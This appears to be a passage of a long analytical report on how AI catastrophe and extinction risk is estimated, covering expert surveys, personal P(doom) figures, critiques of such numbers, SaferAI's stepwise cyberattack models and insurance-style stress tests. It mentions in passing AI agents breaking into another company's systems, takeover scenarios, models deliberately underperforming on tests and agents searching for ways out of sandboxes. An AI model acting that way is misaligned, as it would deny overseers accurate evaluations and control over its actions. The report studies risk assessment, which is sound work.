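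The institute's panel also answered a question with a low threshold, which allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event happened, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

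| Question | What counts | Chance within about five years |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, catastrophe | A tenth of humanity dies | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| Panel, major harm | 50 deaths or $100 billion | About 16% |
| Delphi study, dangerous capabilities | A million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | 21.5% |

Changing the definition moves the panel most of the way to the Delphi result, so the gap between them doesn't imply that the two groups hold very different views about mass death. The comparison can't show how much of the change is due to the $100 billion threshold alone, because the 50-death threshold is so low that one air crash could meet it. The Delphi figures are also averages rather than medians, and they assume no new precautions.

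Reports of the estimates soon left out the definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% chance, within five years, of AI becoming dangerously good at weapons or doing harm "that could kill millions". In MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks of this size as intolerable. They certainly would if the harm were a million deaths, but it is much less clear that a nuclear regulator would say the same about lost wages.

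The risks behind the 24 probabilities also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the probabilities would count some harms twice. Eighteen risks at 10% each would give an impossible total of 180%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the 10% threshold is only a reference point, and that small changes to the harm scale could move some risks above or below it.

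### Personal estimates in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue what people intend, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A colleague, Jacob Coxon, had resigned the day before and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not the company's, and called the risk from present models low.

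Other well-known researchers backed the warning. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knew how to estimate it. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave no number at first. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Two months later, in lectures published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

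These statements are hard to compare because Hubinger and Hinton meant the death of everyone, while Christiano meant AI taking power, which some people might survive. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects more estimates. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". The AI researcher Yann LeCun says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

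Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026). Irving adds that the figure is not meant to be precise and reflects basic debates that nobody has settled. Irving was unusually open about its origin in a statement translated by the Ukrainian news site Glavred in *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*. Irving said that a few years earlier the most honest answer had seemed to be somewhere from 10% to 90%, and that 50% was the middle of a range Irving could not narrow further.

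The 50% is therefore a summary of ignorance, not evidence for 50% over 30%. Lohn's method would have let Irving report that ignorance directly, with a belief of 10% and a plausibility of 90%. A sceptic would object to the lower limit. If Irving's range had started at 0.1% instead of 10%, the simple average would still have been about 45%, but the midpoint on a log-odds scale would have dropped to about 9%. The important claim is that nobody can reasonably go below 10%, and defending it requires an argument about AI rather than about averages.

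### What moves the numbers

Small changes in wording can change estimates of the same catastrophe. AI Impacts gave different groups of researchers different versions of its question. The median was 5% when the question asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment from any advance in AI, and 10% when it asked only about cases in which humans fail to control AI. The second question covers only some of the cases in the first, so its probability can't be higher. Describing how the catastrophe would happen probably made it easier to imagine.

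The format matters even more for very small probabilities. In work connected with the tournament, the public's median estimate of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers changed the phrasing. People rarely think in numbers this small, and someone answering in percentages would have to write 0.0000067% to say 1 in 15 million, so an estimate of 1% or 2% may just mean "very unlikely".

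Experts also differ in what they assume about how people will respond to the risk. Christiano's estimate of even odds assumes hardly any restraint, while a forecast of 1% may assume that governments will step in. If it does, and officials decide not to step in because the risk is only 1%, the forecast no longer applies. Asteroid forecasts mostly avoid this problem because asteroids occur naturally, so analysts can estimate the danger before considering what people would do about it. But people build AI, and making it do what customers want is part of making it sell, so forecasters have no clear baseline of AI development "without safety measures."

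The choice of respondents can also affect the estimates. In the tournament, 42% of the selected experts had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Among 59 people invited to a 2026 summit on existential risk, the median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. This is unsurprising, since people who thought the risk was negligible would be unlikely to choose that work. But selection doesn't show which group is right. Specialists may also worry more because they know more about the risk, as volcanologists do about volcanoes.

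Interests are the hardest influence on these estimates to measure. The philosopher Carissa Véliz suggests in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that for some people these forecasts are partly a marketing strategy, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Véliz adds that executives may think their money and bunkers protect them. Marketing could well explain some statements by chief executives, but it is a poor explanation for Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic, or for Hubinger's post, which said that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Companies that want to avoid regulation also have a reason to prefer low estimates.

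### Forecasts that have come due

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the tournament's short-term questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute scored in 2025, so those results give little reason to prefer the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July of that year.

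People's accuracy on the resolved questions was not clearly related to their estimates of long-run risk, so the scores can't settle the dispute. The scores do weaken the usual argument for trusting superforecasters over specialists, at least on AI, but they don't show that the specialists' 3% is right, because someone can predict how fast AI improves and still misjudge whether it will kill anyone.

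An earlier result suggested the opposite. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the tournament, people who better predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. But predicting those forecasts tests how well someone knows the crowd's opinion. Most of the crowd were superforecasters with low estimates, so it isn't surprising that people with similar views predicted them well.

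The two sides have not moved closer to agreement so far. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even with money on offer. A later project had 22 people argue about AI and look for near-term events that would show who was right. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from their general views of how the world works. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 74% of participants on the newer panel stayed within one point of their original answer on a scale of AI's eventual importance.

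Harford suggests tracking smaller losses, which are observable and may be evidence about larger ones. This is like counting near-accidents at reactors. Tracking them would help most if people agreed beforehand how many small disasters should change their estimate of a large one.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all of these numbers. They argued this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They republished it there in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface in which they say the newer estimates are no more rigorous. They object to using extinction probabilities to justify policy, but not to forecasting in general (Narayanan advises the Forecasting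 Research Institute's panel).

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state that limits people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, must give them a reason they could accept, and a number alone is not such a reason. Someone can justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or their own record as a forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

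People have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as precedents, but neither is similar enough to help predict whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity is a matter of degree, and Christiano thinks that closer cases have begun to appear. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Christiano argues that the episode followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents neither treated people as obstacles nor aimed to seize power. Those are large exceptions, but investigators can study such incidents in detail, which makes them better evidence than the industrial revolution, though nobody can yet turn them into a probability.

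Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them work out how often large ones should happen and how much damage they would do. No comparable theory seems to exist for how AI will develop or how governments will respond. The reasons participants gave in the tournament support this view, because they were mostly stories about what an AI might do. Engineers had no complete theory of reactor accidents either, but they could break an accident down into component failures with known rates.

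Estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI rest on the forecaster's judgment, and these judgments vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts in a forecasting tournament said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said almost zero, so the estimates differed at least a hundredfold. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes a December 2024 survey with quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, and a reader replied that 2% and 17% call for very similar policies. The reader is right about a cheap safety measure with a break-even probability of 0.2%, because both estimates exceed it. But a measure with a break-even probability of 10% is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is 17% and not if it is 2%.

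They also argue that a good track record can't justify the estimates, because forecasters lose little in scoring when they overstate rare risks. If two forecasters knew every true probability, but one never reported less than 1%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show which was better using the Brier score. This argument is strong when the dispute is between 1% and one in a million, but not when someone says 10%. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 29 independent events and none happens, the forecaster is probably too pessimistic, because there would be less than a 5% chance of that record if 10% were correct. But it is hard to find 29 events that are similar enough to an AI catastrophe, so the premise about track records depends on the one about past cases.

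Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is that the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high P(doom) can signal commitment to a cause. Averaging the estimates doesn't remove the bias if most forecasters share it. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a common scoring rule that gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and is wrong. The rule rewards an unsure forecaster for reporting the average of their range, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote, so their claim that the forecaster should report the top of the range goes too far.

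They leave out reasons why estimates might be too low because they think people who want to restrict freedom should carry the burden of proof. That is a view about fairness, not evidence of whether the estimates are too high or too low. The Olympiad forecasts suggest that low estimates deserve as much suspicion as high ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader asked how they know that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it, and why a policy shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that someone who dismisses the danger must either be confident that it is negligible or think that a real danger can be ignored, and that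 both positions are unreasonable.

Both replies undermine the conclusion but not the premises. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons not to use 3% or 0.38% in a cost-benefit calculation as if someone had measured it, but it doesn't follow that governments should act as though the probability were close to zero. A European court let the EU ban an antibiotic in animal feed without a full risk assessment, as long as there was scientific evidence of danger. People who want to restrict AI could likewise argue from experiments and incidents instead of P(doom). They would then have to show that the evidence is good enough, which is more useful to argue about than the probability.

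### Acting without an agreed probability

In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani set out what they would do instead. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the idea that it could automate AI research. But they expect people and organisations to change slowly, which would limit how fast AI changes society. They want many defences against AI risks, of which making the models safe is only one, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. They expect very capable models to stay widely available, so they don't think it will be enough to keep the models from people who would misuse them.

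This fits their earlier advice, because better defences against cyberattacks or new diseases are worth having whether the chance of extinction is 0.01% or 10%. The slowness of organisations to adopt AI is less reassuring about deliberate harm. A hospital has to retrain staff and get approval before AI changes how it treats patients, but a criminal or an AI system can break into the hospital's computers without waiting for either. Resilience would also help little if Christiano is right that an uncontrolled group of AI systems could overthrow a government as early as next year.

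The mathematician Timothy Gowers responded differently to similar uncertainty. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes joining the scientific panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. He had long relied on the objection that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. He came to see this as a first-layer argument, meaning one that occurs to people immediately and to which others have long had answers. He still declines to argue for any particular view of the risk.

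The case for doing something anyway is a short calculation. If mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be

0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million

This calculation works without an estimate of the total risk, since a fall from 10% to 9.9% saves as many expected lives as a fall from 1% to 0.9%. But the 0.1-point reduction is as much of a guess as anyone's P(doom). If the real reduction were one in a billion, the same formula would give about eight lives. Mathematicians' time costs little enough that even a very small effect would justify some of it. The pause in AI development that Irving wants would cost far more, so it needs better evidence that the danger is real and that a pause would reduce it.

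## Modelling AI risk step by step

Nobody has data on AI catastrophes, but there is some data on how often ransomware gangs attack companies, what an attack costs, and which hacking exercises an AI system can solve. Some researchers therefore ask experts narrower questions about these things instead of asking for the chance of a catastrophe, and calculate the risk from the answers. Nuclear engineers use a similar method when they estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps.

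### Forecasts that depend on a test

The simplest way to model AI risk in steps is to add one condition to the question experts are asked. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their orders.

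Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it in April 2025, a few months after they answered.

By the experts' own estimates, the risk was then five times the baseline unless the safeguards were in place. Some of them might reply that the test was a poor guide to whether AI can help someone make a weapon. That could well be true, but then the 1.5% was an estimate for a more dangerous AI than the one the question described. Ten years without such an epidemic would be consistent with either figure, since the chance of that is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%.

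*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports a similar survey about programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and destroy data. When respondents imagined that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write break-in code as good as an elite hacker's, their median estimate of the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it.

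### From a ransomware gang to a yearly loss

A single condition can't show which part of an attack AI makes easier. The research group SaferAI, which also produced the comparison of industries by Touzet and colleagues, divides the question much further. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

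Combining every type of attacker, target and attack could give 560 scenarios, so the researchers began by choosing nine. These range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that steals another state's secrets. In one, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a web application. The gang steals the company's files, locks them, and demands about $100,000.

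For each scenario, the expected damage per year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, the modellers divide the attack into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK. They assume that the attacker must succeed at every step, and multiply the chances as in an event tree. These invented figures illustrate the calculation:

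| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 130 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of getting in | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of then stealing and locking the files | 40% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $195 million |

None of the inputs even doubles, but the damage almost quadruples because the increases multiply.

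The modellers filled in the "without AI" column from police reports, security companies' data and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI much. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed each model. To test whether reviewers could catch mistakes, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of them, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and noticing a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

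For the "with AI" column, the modellers chose two tests to measure what AI can do. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, which the modellers ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts then answered questions such as "If this is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, what is the chance that a gang using it gets in?" They did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty. The ransomware model has ten factors, so each expert made 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts followed the IDEA protocol.

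Finally, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of yearly damage. Because each run uses only one expert, the distribution preserves the experts' disagreements, as the mixture distributions for reactor pipes do.

The method's main advantage is that the experts judge levels of ability rather than particular products, so when a company releases a new model, analysts can give it the two tests and read off an estimate without reassembling the panel.

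### What the cyberattack models found

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They had time for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented specialists.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Together, these differences could make the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk more than ten times the simulated one. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low, unless the human experts' estimates were too high.

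The researchers set AI ability to match the best scores of October 2025, which were 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. At that level, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. If AI could solve every task on both tests, expected damage would be higher still. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

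In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and this alone can lower an average. Suppose the baseline allows a one-in-20 chance of a $20 million loss and otherwise a loss of $1 million. The average is $1.95 million. An estimator who thinks AI makes the typical attack worse but forgets the extreme case might answer $1.2 million, which is more than a third lower.

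The human experts' answers had the opposite pattern. Their average was higher than at least three quarters of the simulation runs, so a small share of extreme runs had a large effect on the estimate. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers and the damage than about probabilities, and their disagreement about those two quantities grew as the AI in the question became more capable. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

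In the cyberattack report, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think they can help people decide which risks to deal with first. Even that seems optimistic for now, because a defender who ranked the nine scenarios would be relying mostly on simulated experts, whose narrow ranges helped push the estimates for two scenarios below zero.

### One hard question or fifty easier ones

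In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's plain summary of the work, a reader named Fabien doubted that the multiplication was worth the trouble. Fabien suggested that it might be better to describe the AI system to cybersecurity experts and ask how much damage they expect, because they can allow for things the formula leaves out, such as companies spending more on defence once attacks become expensive.

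SaferAI's researchers answered that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more easily. They also cited studies from 1988 to 1996 that favoured splitting questions up. Fabien replied that easy agreement was a bad reason to prefer the method. If experts agree about each step but not about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the steps, and a model the organisers chose hides that disagreement.

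Fabien is right that agreement between estimates doesn't show that the model behind them is correct. When eight European teams estimated the reliability of a reactor's backup water system, their answers converged once they all used the same fault tree and data, but the tree could still have been wrong. SaferAI's researchers make a good point in reply: people asked to estimate the whole risk directly may be imagining quite different attacks. They want to try both approaches in future and use the direct estimates to find out where their model is unrealistic. That seems the best plan, since a large gap between the two results would at least show that one of them is wrong.

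### Weak points in the chain

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 specialists discussed what such models still lack. The open questions include which data to use, how finely to divide a risk, how many scenarios are enough, how to test the result, and who should keep the model up to date. Several of these problems already appear in SaferAI's work.

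Test scores may be a poor guide to real harm. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether an AI system can deceive people, but the scenario with the largest increase was phishing, which depends on deception. Some experts complained that the task in a question had little to do with the step they were estimating.

The factors also depend on each other. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals will try them, and companies may then improve their defences. Suppose there are equally likely to be 1,000 or 3,000 attempts a year, and the success rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. Multiplying the averages gives 200 successful attacks a year. But if the higher number of attempts always occurs with the higher success rate, the true average is 250, and if it always occurs with the lower rate, the true average is 150. SaferAI's researchers know how to model such links, but they would have to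 ask the experts for even more estimates.

An error in testing could affect the estimates for every step at once. If the testers fail to draw out an AI system's best performance, or the system deliberately does badly, the scores will be too low and so will every estimate based on them. This is a common-cause failure, and Murray and colleagues expect it to outweigh every other source of error in a large set of models.

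SaferAI's models also assume that criminals have full use of the AI, and they leave out new defences. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Defenders use AI as well, and GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* acknowledges that AI's net effect on cybercrime could even be good. But the method probably underestimates rare, enormous losses, because experts estimate averages and people find it hard to allow for extremes.

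A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and AI keeps changing in the meantime. Tying their estimates to test scores helps only until an AI system solves every task, after which the test can't distinguish it from a better one. The number of potential attackers changes too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that some hacking tasks that beginners and fairly technical people couldn't do with the chatbots of 2025 are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

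The hardest problem is attacks that the model leaves out. SaferAI favoured scenarios that were common in the past, which is sensible for the next year but excludes much of what people fear from AI. An entirely new kind of attack has a baseline of zero, so multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear methods depend on engineers being able to list most failures in advance. That is much harder for a system that people use for almost anything and whose mistakes can look like correct answers.

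One response is to search more systematically. The workshop paper describes a framework in which assessors go through an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace what harm each could lead to, and then work backwards from possible harms. They assign broad bands of risk instead of exact probabilities. In the 2025 methods paper, SaferAI's researchers expected their approach to work for the risk that people lose control of an AI system, but they now say they are pursuing a "very different", more qualitative approach to that risk.

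### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

In *Dark Speculation* (2025), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Ezell and other colleagues, proposes that one group work only on imagining new AI catastrophes and writing detailed accounts of them, including what might have stopped them. Insurance underwriters, who decide what cover to sell and at what price, would then separately estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost. Officials would combine the results, and the groups would repeat the exercise regularly.

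The paper sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies on history counts only the first kind. If a disaster with a 1% yearly chance would cost $100 billion, leaving it out makes the expected yearly loss $1 billion too low. Each new story describes a disaster that nobody had thought of before, so that someone can estimate it. Kaplan and Garrick meant their "other" category to cover unimagined disasters, but they gave analysts no way to fill it.

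Keeping the groups apart is a good idea, because people who have spent months writing a story are likely to find it convincing. The underwriters may find it convincing too. AI Impacts got a higher median when it asked researchers about one route to catastrophe than when it asked about all of them. Carpenter et al. expect underwriting to temper exaggerated fears, and it might, but vivid detail could just as easily raise the estimates.

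Detail also makes the probability harder to use. The paper opens with a scenario from the US Treasury in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The chance of exactly that attack is practically zero. An underwriter would have to estimate the chance of any reasonably similar attack, and the estimate would depend on what counts as similar.

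### Copying the terrorism exercise

The Atlanta bomb comes from an existing Treasury exercise. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and promised to pay most of the losses above a certain level. The Treasury now sends insurers a hypothetical attack each year and asks what it would cost them. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (August 2026), Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit argue that the Treasury should do the same for AI.

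In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and how long the cloud service stays down. Each insurer estimates its losses from property damage, interrupted business and injuries, then works out how much it would pay and how much the government would. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% respond. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced losses of more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

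One objection is that an AI catastrophe could be global, with one disaster setting off others. Carpenter argues in the essay that much of the damage would still be of kinds insurers know. This argument works well for estimating the size of losses, because a hospital without its computers loses about as much whether a criminal or an AI agent shut them down.

But the Treasury asks insurers to estimate only losses, not probabilities. The exercise is a stress test, like those for banks, so it can't show that underwriters would be good at estimating probabilities, which is the harder half of the job *Dark Speculation* proposes for them. It also weakens the essay's claim that underwriting would play down the least plausible catastrophes, because an insurer told to assume a disaster happens has no reason to discount it. The essay points out that terrorism looked uninsurable in 2001 and has a thriving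 insurance market today. That market depends on the government's promise to cover the largest losses, so its success doesn't show that insurers learned to price them.

Insurers are at an early stage with AI. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the money or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes insurers' difficulties with AI to missing data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. It recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's reporting system. Such a database would help with common losses well before it helped with catastrophes.

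A yearly AI exercise still looks worth trying because it could reveal, for instance, that dozens of insurers are counting on the same cloud provider to recover within a week.

### Checking a model against events

SaferAI has mostly tested its method by checking for agreement. The simulated experts gave similar answers when the researchers switched between the two hacking tests, and they reasoned similarly to one of two groups of human experts. The methods paper acknowledges that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

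A better check is to publish a prediction before an experiment. Researchers could give the same hacking task to two randomly chosen groups, allow only one to use AI, and compare their success rates. If the modellers had predicted that AI would raise the success rate from 20% to 40% and it rose only to 22%, they would have to explain why. This would test the estimates for single steps, but not those for the number of gangs or the damage they do.

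For those, researchers need records of real attacks. One of SaferAI's models predicts that the number of attacks per gang that both steal and lock files will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench. The researchers think security companies should be able to detect a rise that large. Ransomware is common enough for this check to work, whereas a similar check on reactor meltdowns could take centuries. If a security company normally recorded 1,000 attacks a year and the attacks were independent, chance alone would seldom move the count by more than about 6%, so a doubling would be obvious within a year.

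It would be harder to show that AI caused the rise, because AI systems, defences and criminals' habits all change at once and victims often don't report the crimes. A prediction that damage will rise tenfold is still a useful test of the model, because steady losses would be strong evidence against the model unless defences had improved a great deal.

If the method worked for ransomware, that would be a good reason to trust it for other common crimes. It would be much weaker evidence that the method works for an AI-assisted epidemic, because the attackers, the steps and the defences are all different and there may never be enough cases to count.

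## Whether the methods transfer to advanced AI

Ransomware attacks are common enough that researchers can check a model of them against real cases. Most methods from older industries need more than frequent events. For example, engineers need failure rates for the parts to fill in a fault tree, and backup systems help only if they don't all fail together. The table compares four industries on seven conditions the methods rely on.

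| Condition | Nuclear power | Aviation | Banking | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable design | Yes, plants run for decades | Yes, new models resemble old ones | Partly | No, companies replace models within months |
| Failure data on parts | Yes | Yes, except for software | Good for loans, poor for crises | Little |
| Safeguards that fail separately | Mostly | Mostly | Partly, because banks fail together | Around the model, but not inside it |
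| Frequent small accidents to learn from | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but reporting is patchy |
| Theory that bounds the worst case | Largely | Largely | No | No |
| Experts independent of the industry | Yes | Some | Yes | Few, and companies control their access |
| Regulator able to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the EU, but unclear in the US |

The safe record of earlier AI models is weak evidence about a model with new abilities, even when they share its basic architecture. Developers have built most leading language models on one basic architecture since 2017, much as manufacturers have kept building variations on one jetliner, so someone could dispute the entry on stable design. But a new airliner does the same job as the old one, while a new AI model may do things that no earlier model could. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched expert virologists on a laboratory test years before most of the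 experts in one survey expected any AI to do so.

The entry on safeguards is also arguable. Touzet and colleagues hold that AI systems have no components that can be evaluated independently. That is true of the model itself, but a company also surrounds its model with filters, access controls and sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted programs). Engineers can test these one at a time and record how often each fails. However, an AI agent may search for a way out of its sandbox, a problem that engineers don't face with pumps and their backups.

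AI is closer to banking than to nuclear power in that neither AI nor banking has a theory that limits the worst case. Governments still regulate banks, using capital requirements and stress tests. But a government can put new money into a failed bank, and it may have no comparable remedy for an AI catastrophe.

Whether anyone can block a dangerous model depends on the country. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw one. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to new models and rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. However, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. If both accounts are right,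 American officials can influence a release but have no clear legal power to stop it.

### What five industries have in common

The strongest argument for transfer is that industries with very different technologies have ended up with similar methods. Touzet and colleagues surveyed five industries and found that all of them use both fixed requirements and probabilities, though in different proportions. Aviation, for example, has a fixed requirement that an airliner still be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Banks depend mostly on probabilities and use stress tests as a backstop.

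The US Navy is at the other extreme. Its SUBSAFE programme, which aims to keep submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding, certifies a submarine only on verifiable evidence, such as measurements and test results. The Navy doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments for certification because nobody can verify them. Engineers use probabilities only for new equipment that has no verifiable evidence yet, such as lithium-ion batteries, which might catch fire.

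Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement for AI in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit those risk models, and a regulator would compare the results with a limit it had already set.

The survey shows that industries normally combine approaches, but it is weaker evidence that combining them makes an industry safe, because it didn't include industries that used only one. The finding is also least convincing for cybersecurity, the industry most like AI. Attackers adapt to each new defence, companies keep quiet about break-ins, and one failure can spread to many systems. The "deterministic" tools in cybersecurity include a severity score for software flaws and a method for finding unsafe interactions between parts of a system. Both are useful, but neither guarantees that an attack will fail.

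Touzet and colleagues go further and argue that the probability of some harms must be zero, so they call for research into AI that developers could prove safe. No rule in the five industries reduces the probability of harm to zero, since an aircraft that can survive any single failure may still crash after two. Regulators can also set fixed rules before provably safe AI exists. An inspector could already check a rule such as "No test of hacking ability may run on a computer with a route to the internet."

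### Opaque models, misuse and identical copies

Fixed rules for reactors start from a list of accidents that the plant must withstand. Touzet and colleagues give several reasons why nobody can write such a list for an AI model. People use the same model for countless purposes, and new abilities can surprise its developers. A model can also get around a safety rule, and testers can't safely stage a real loss of control.

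The pace of change makes this worse. The NRC's 1990 study of five reactors took years, but the reactors were still in place when it was finished. An AI company might replace its model several times during a study that long.

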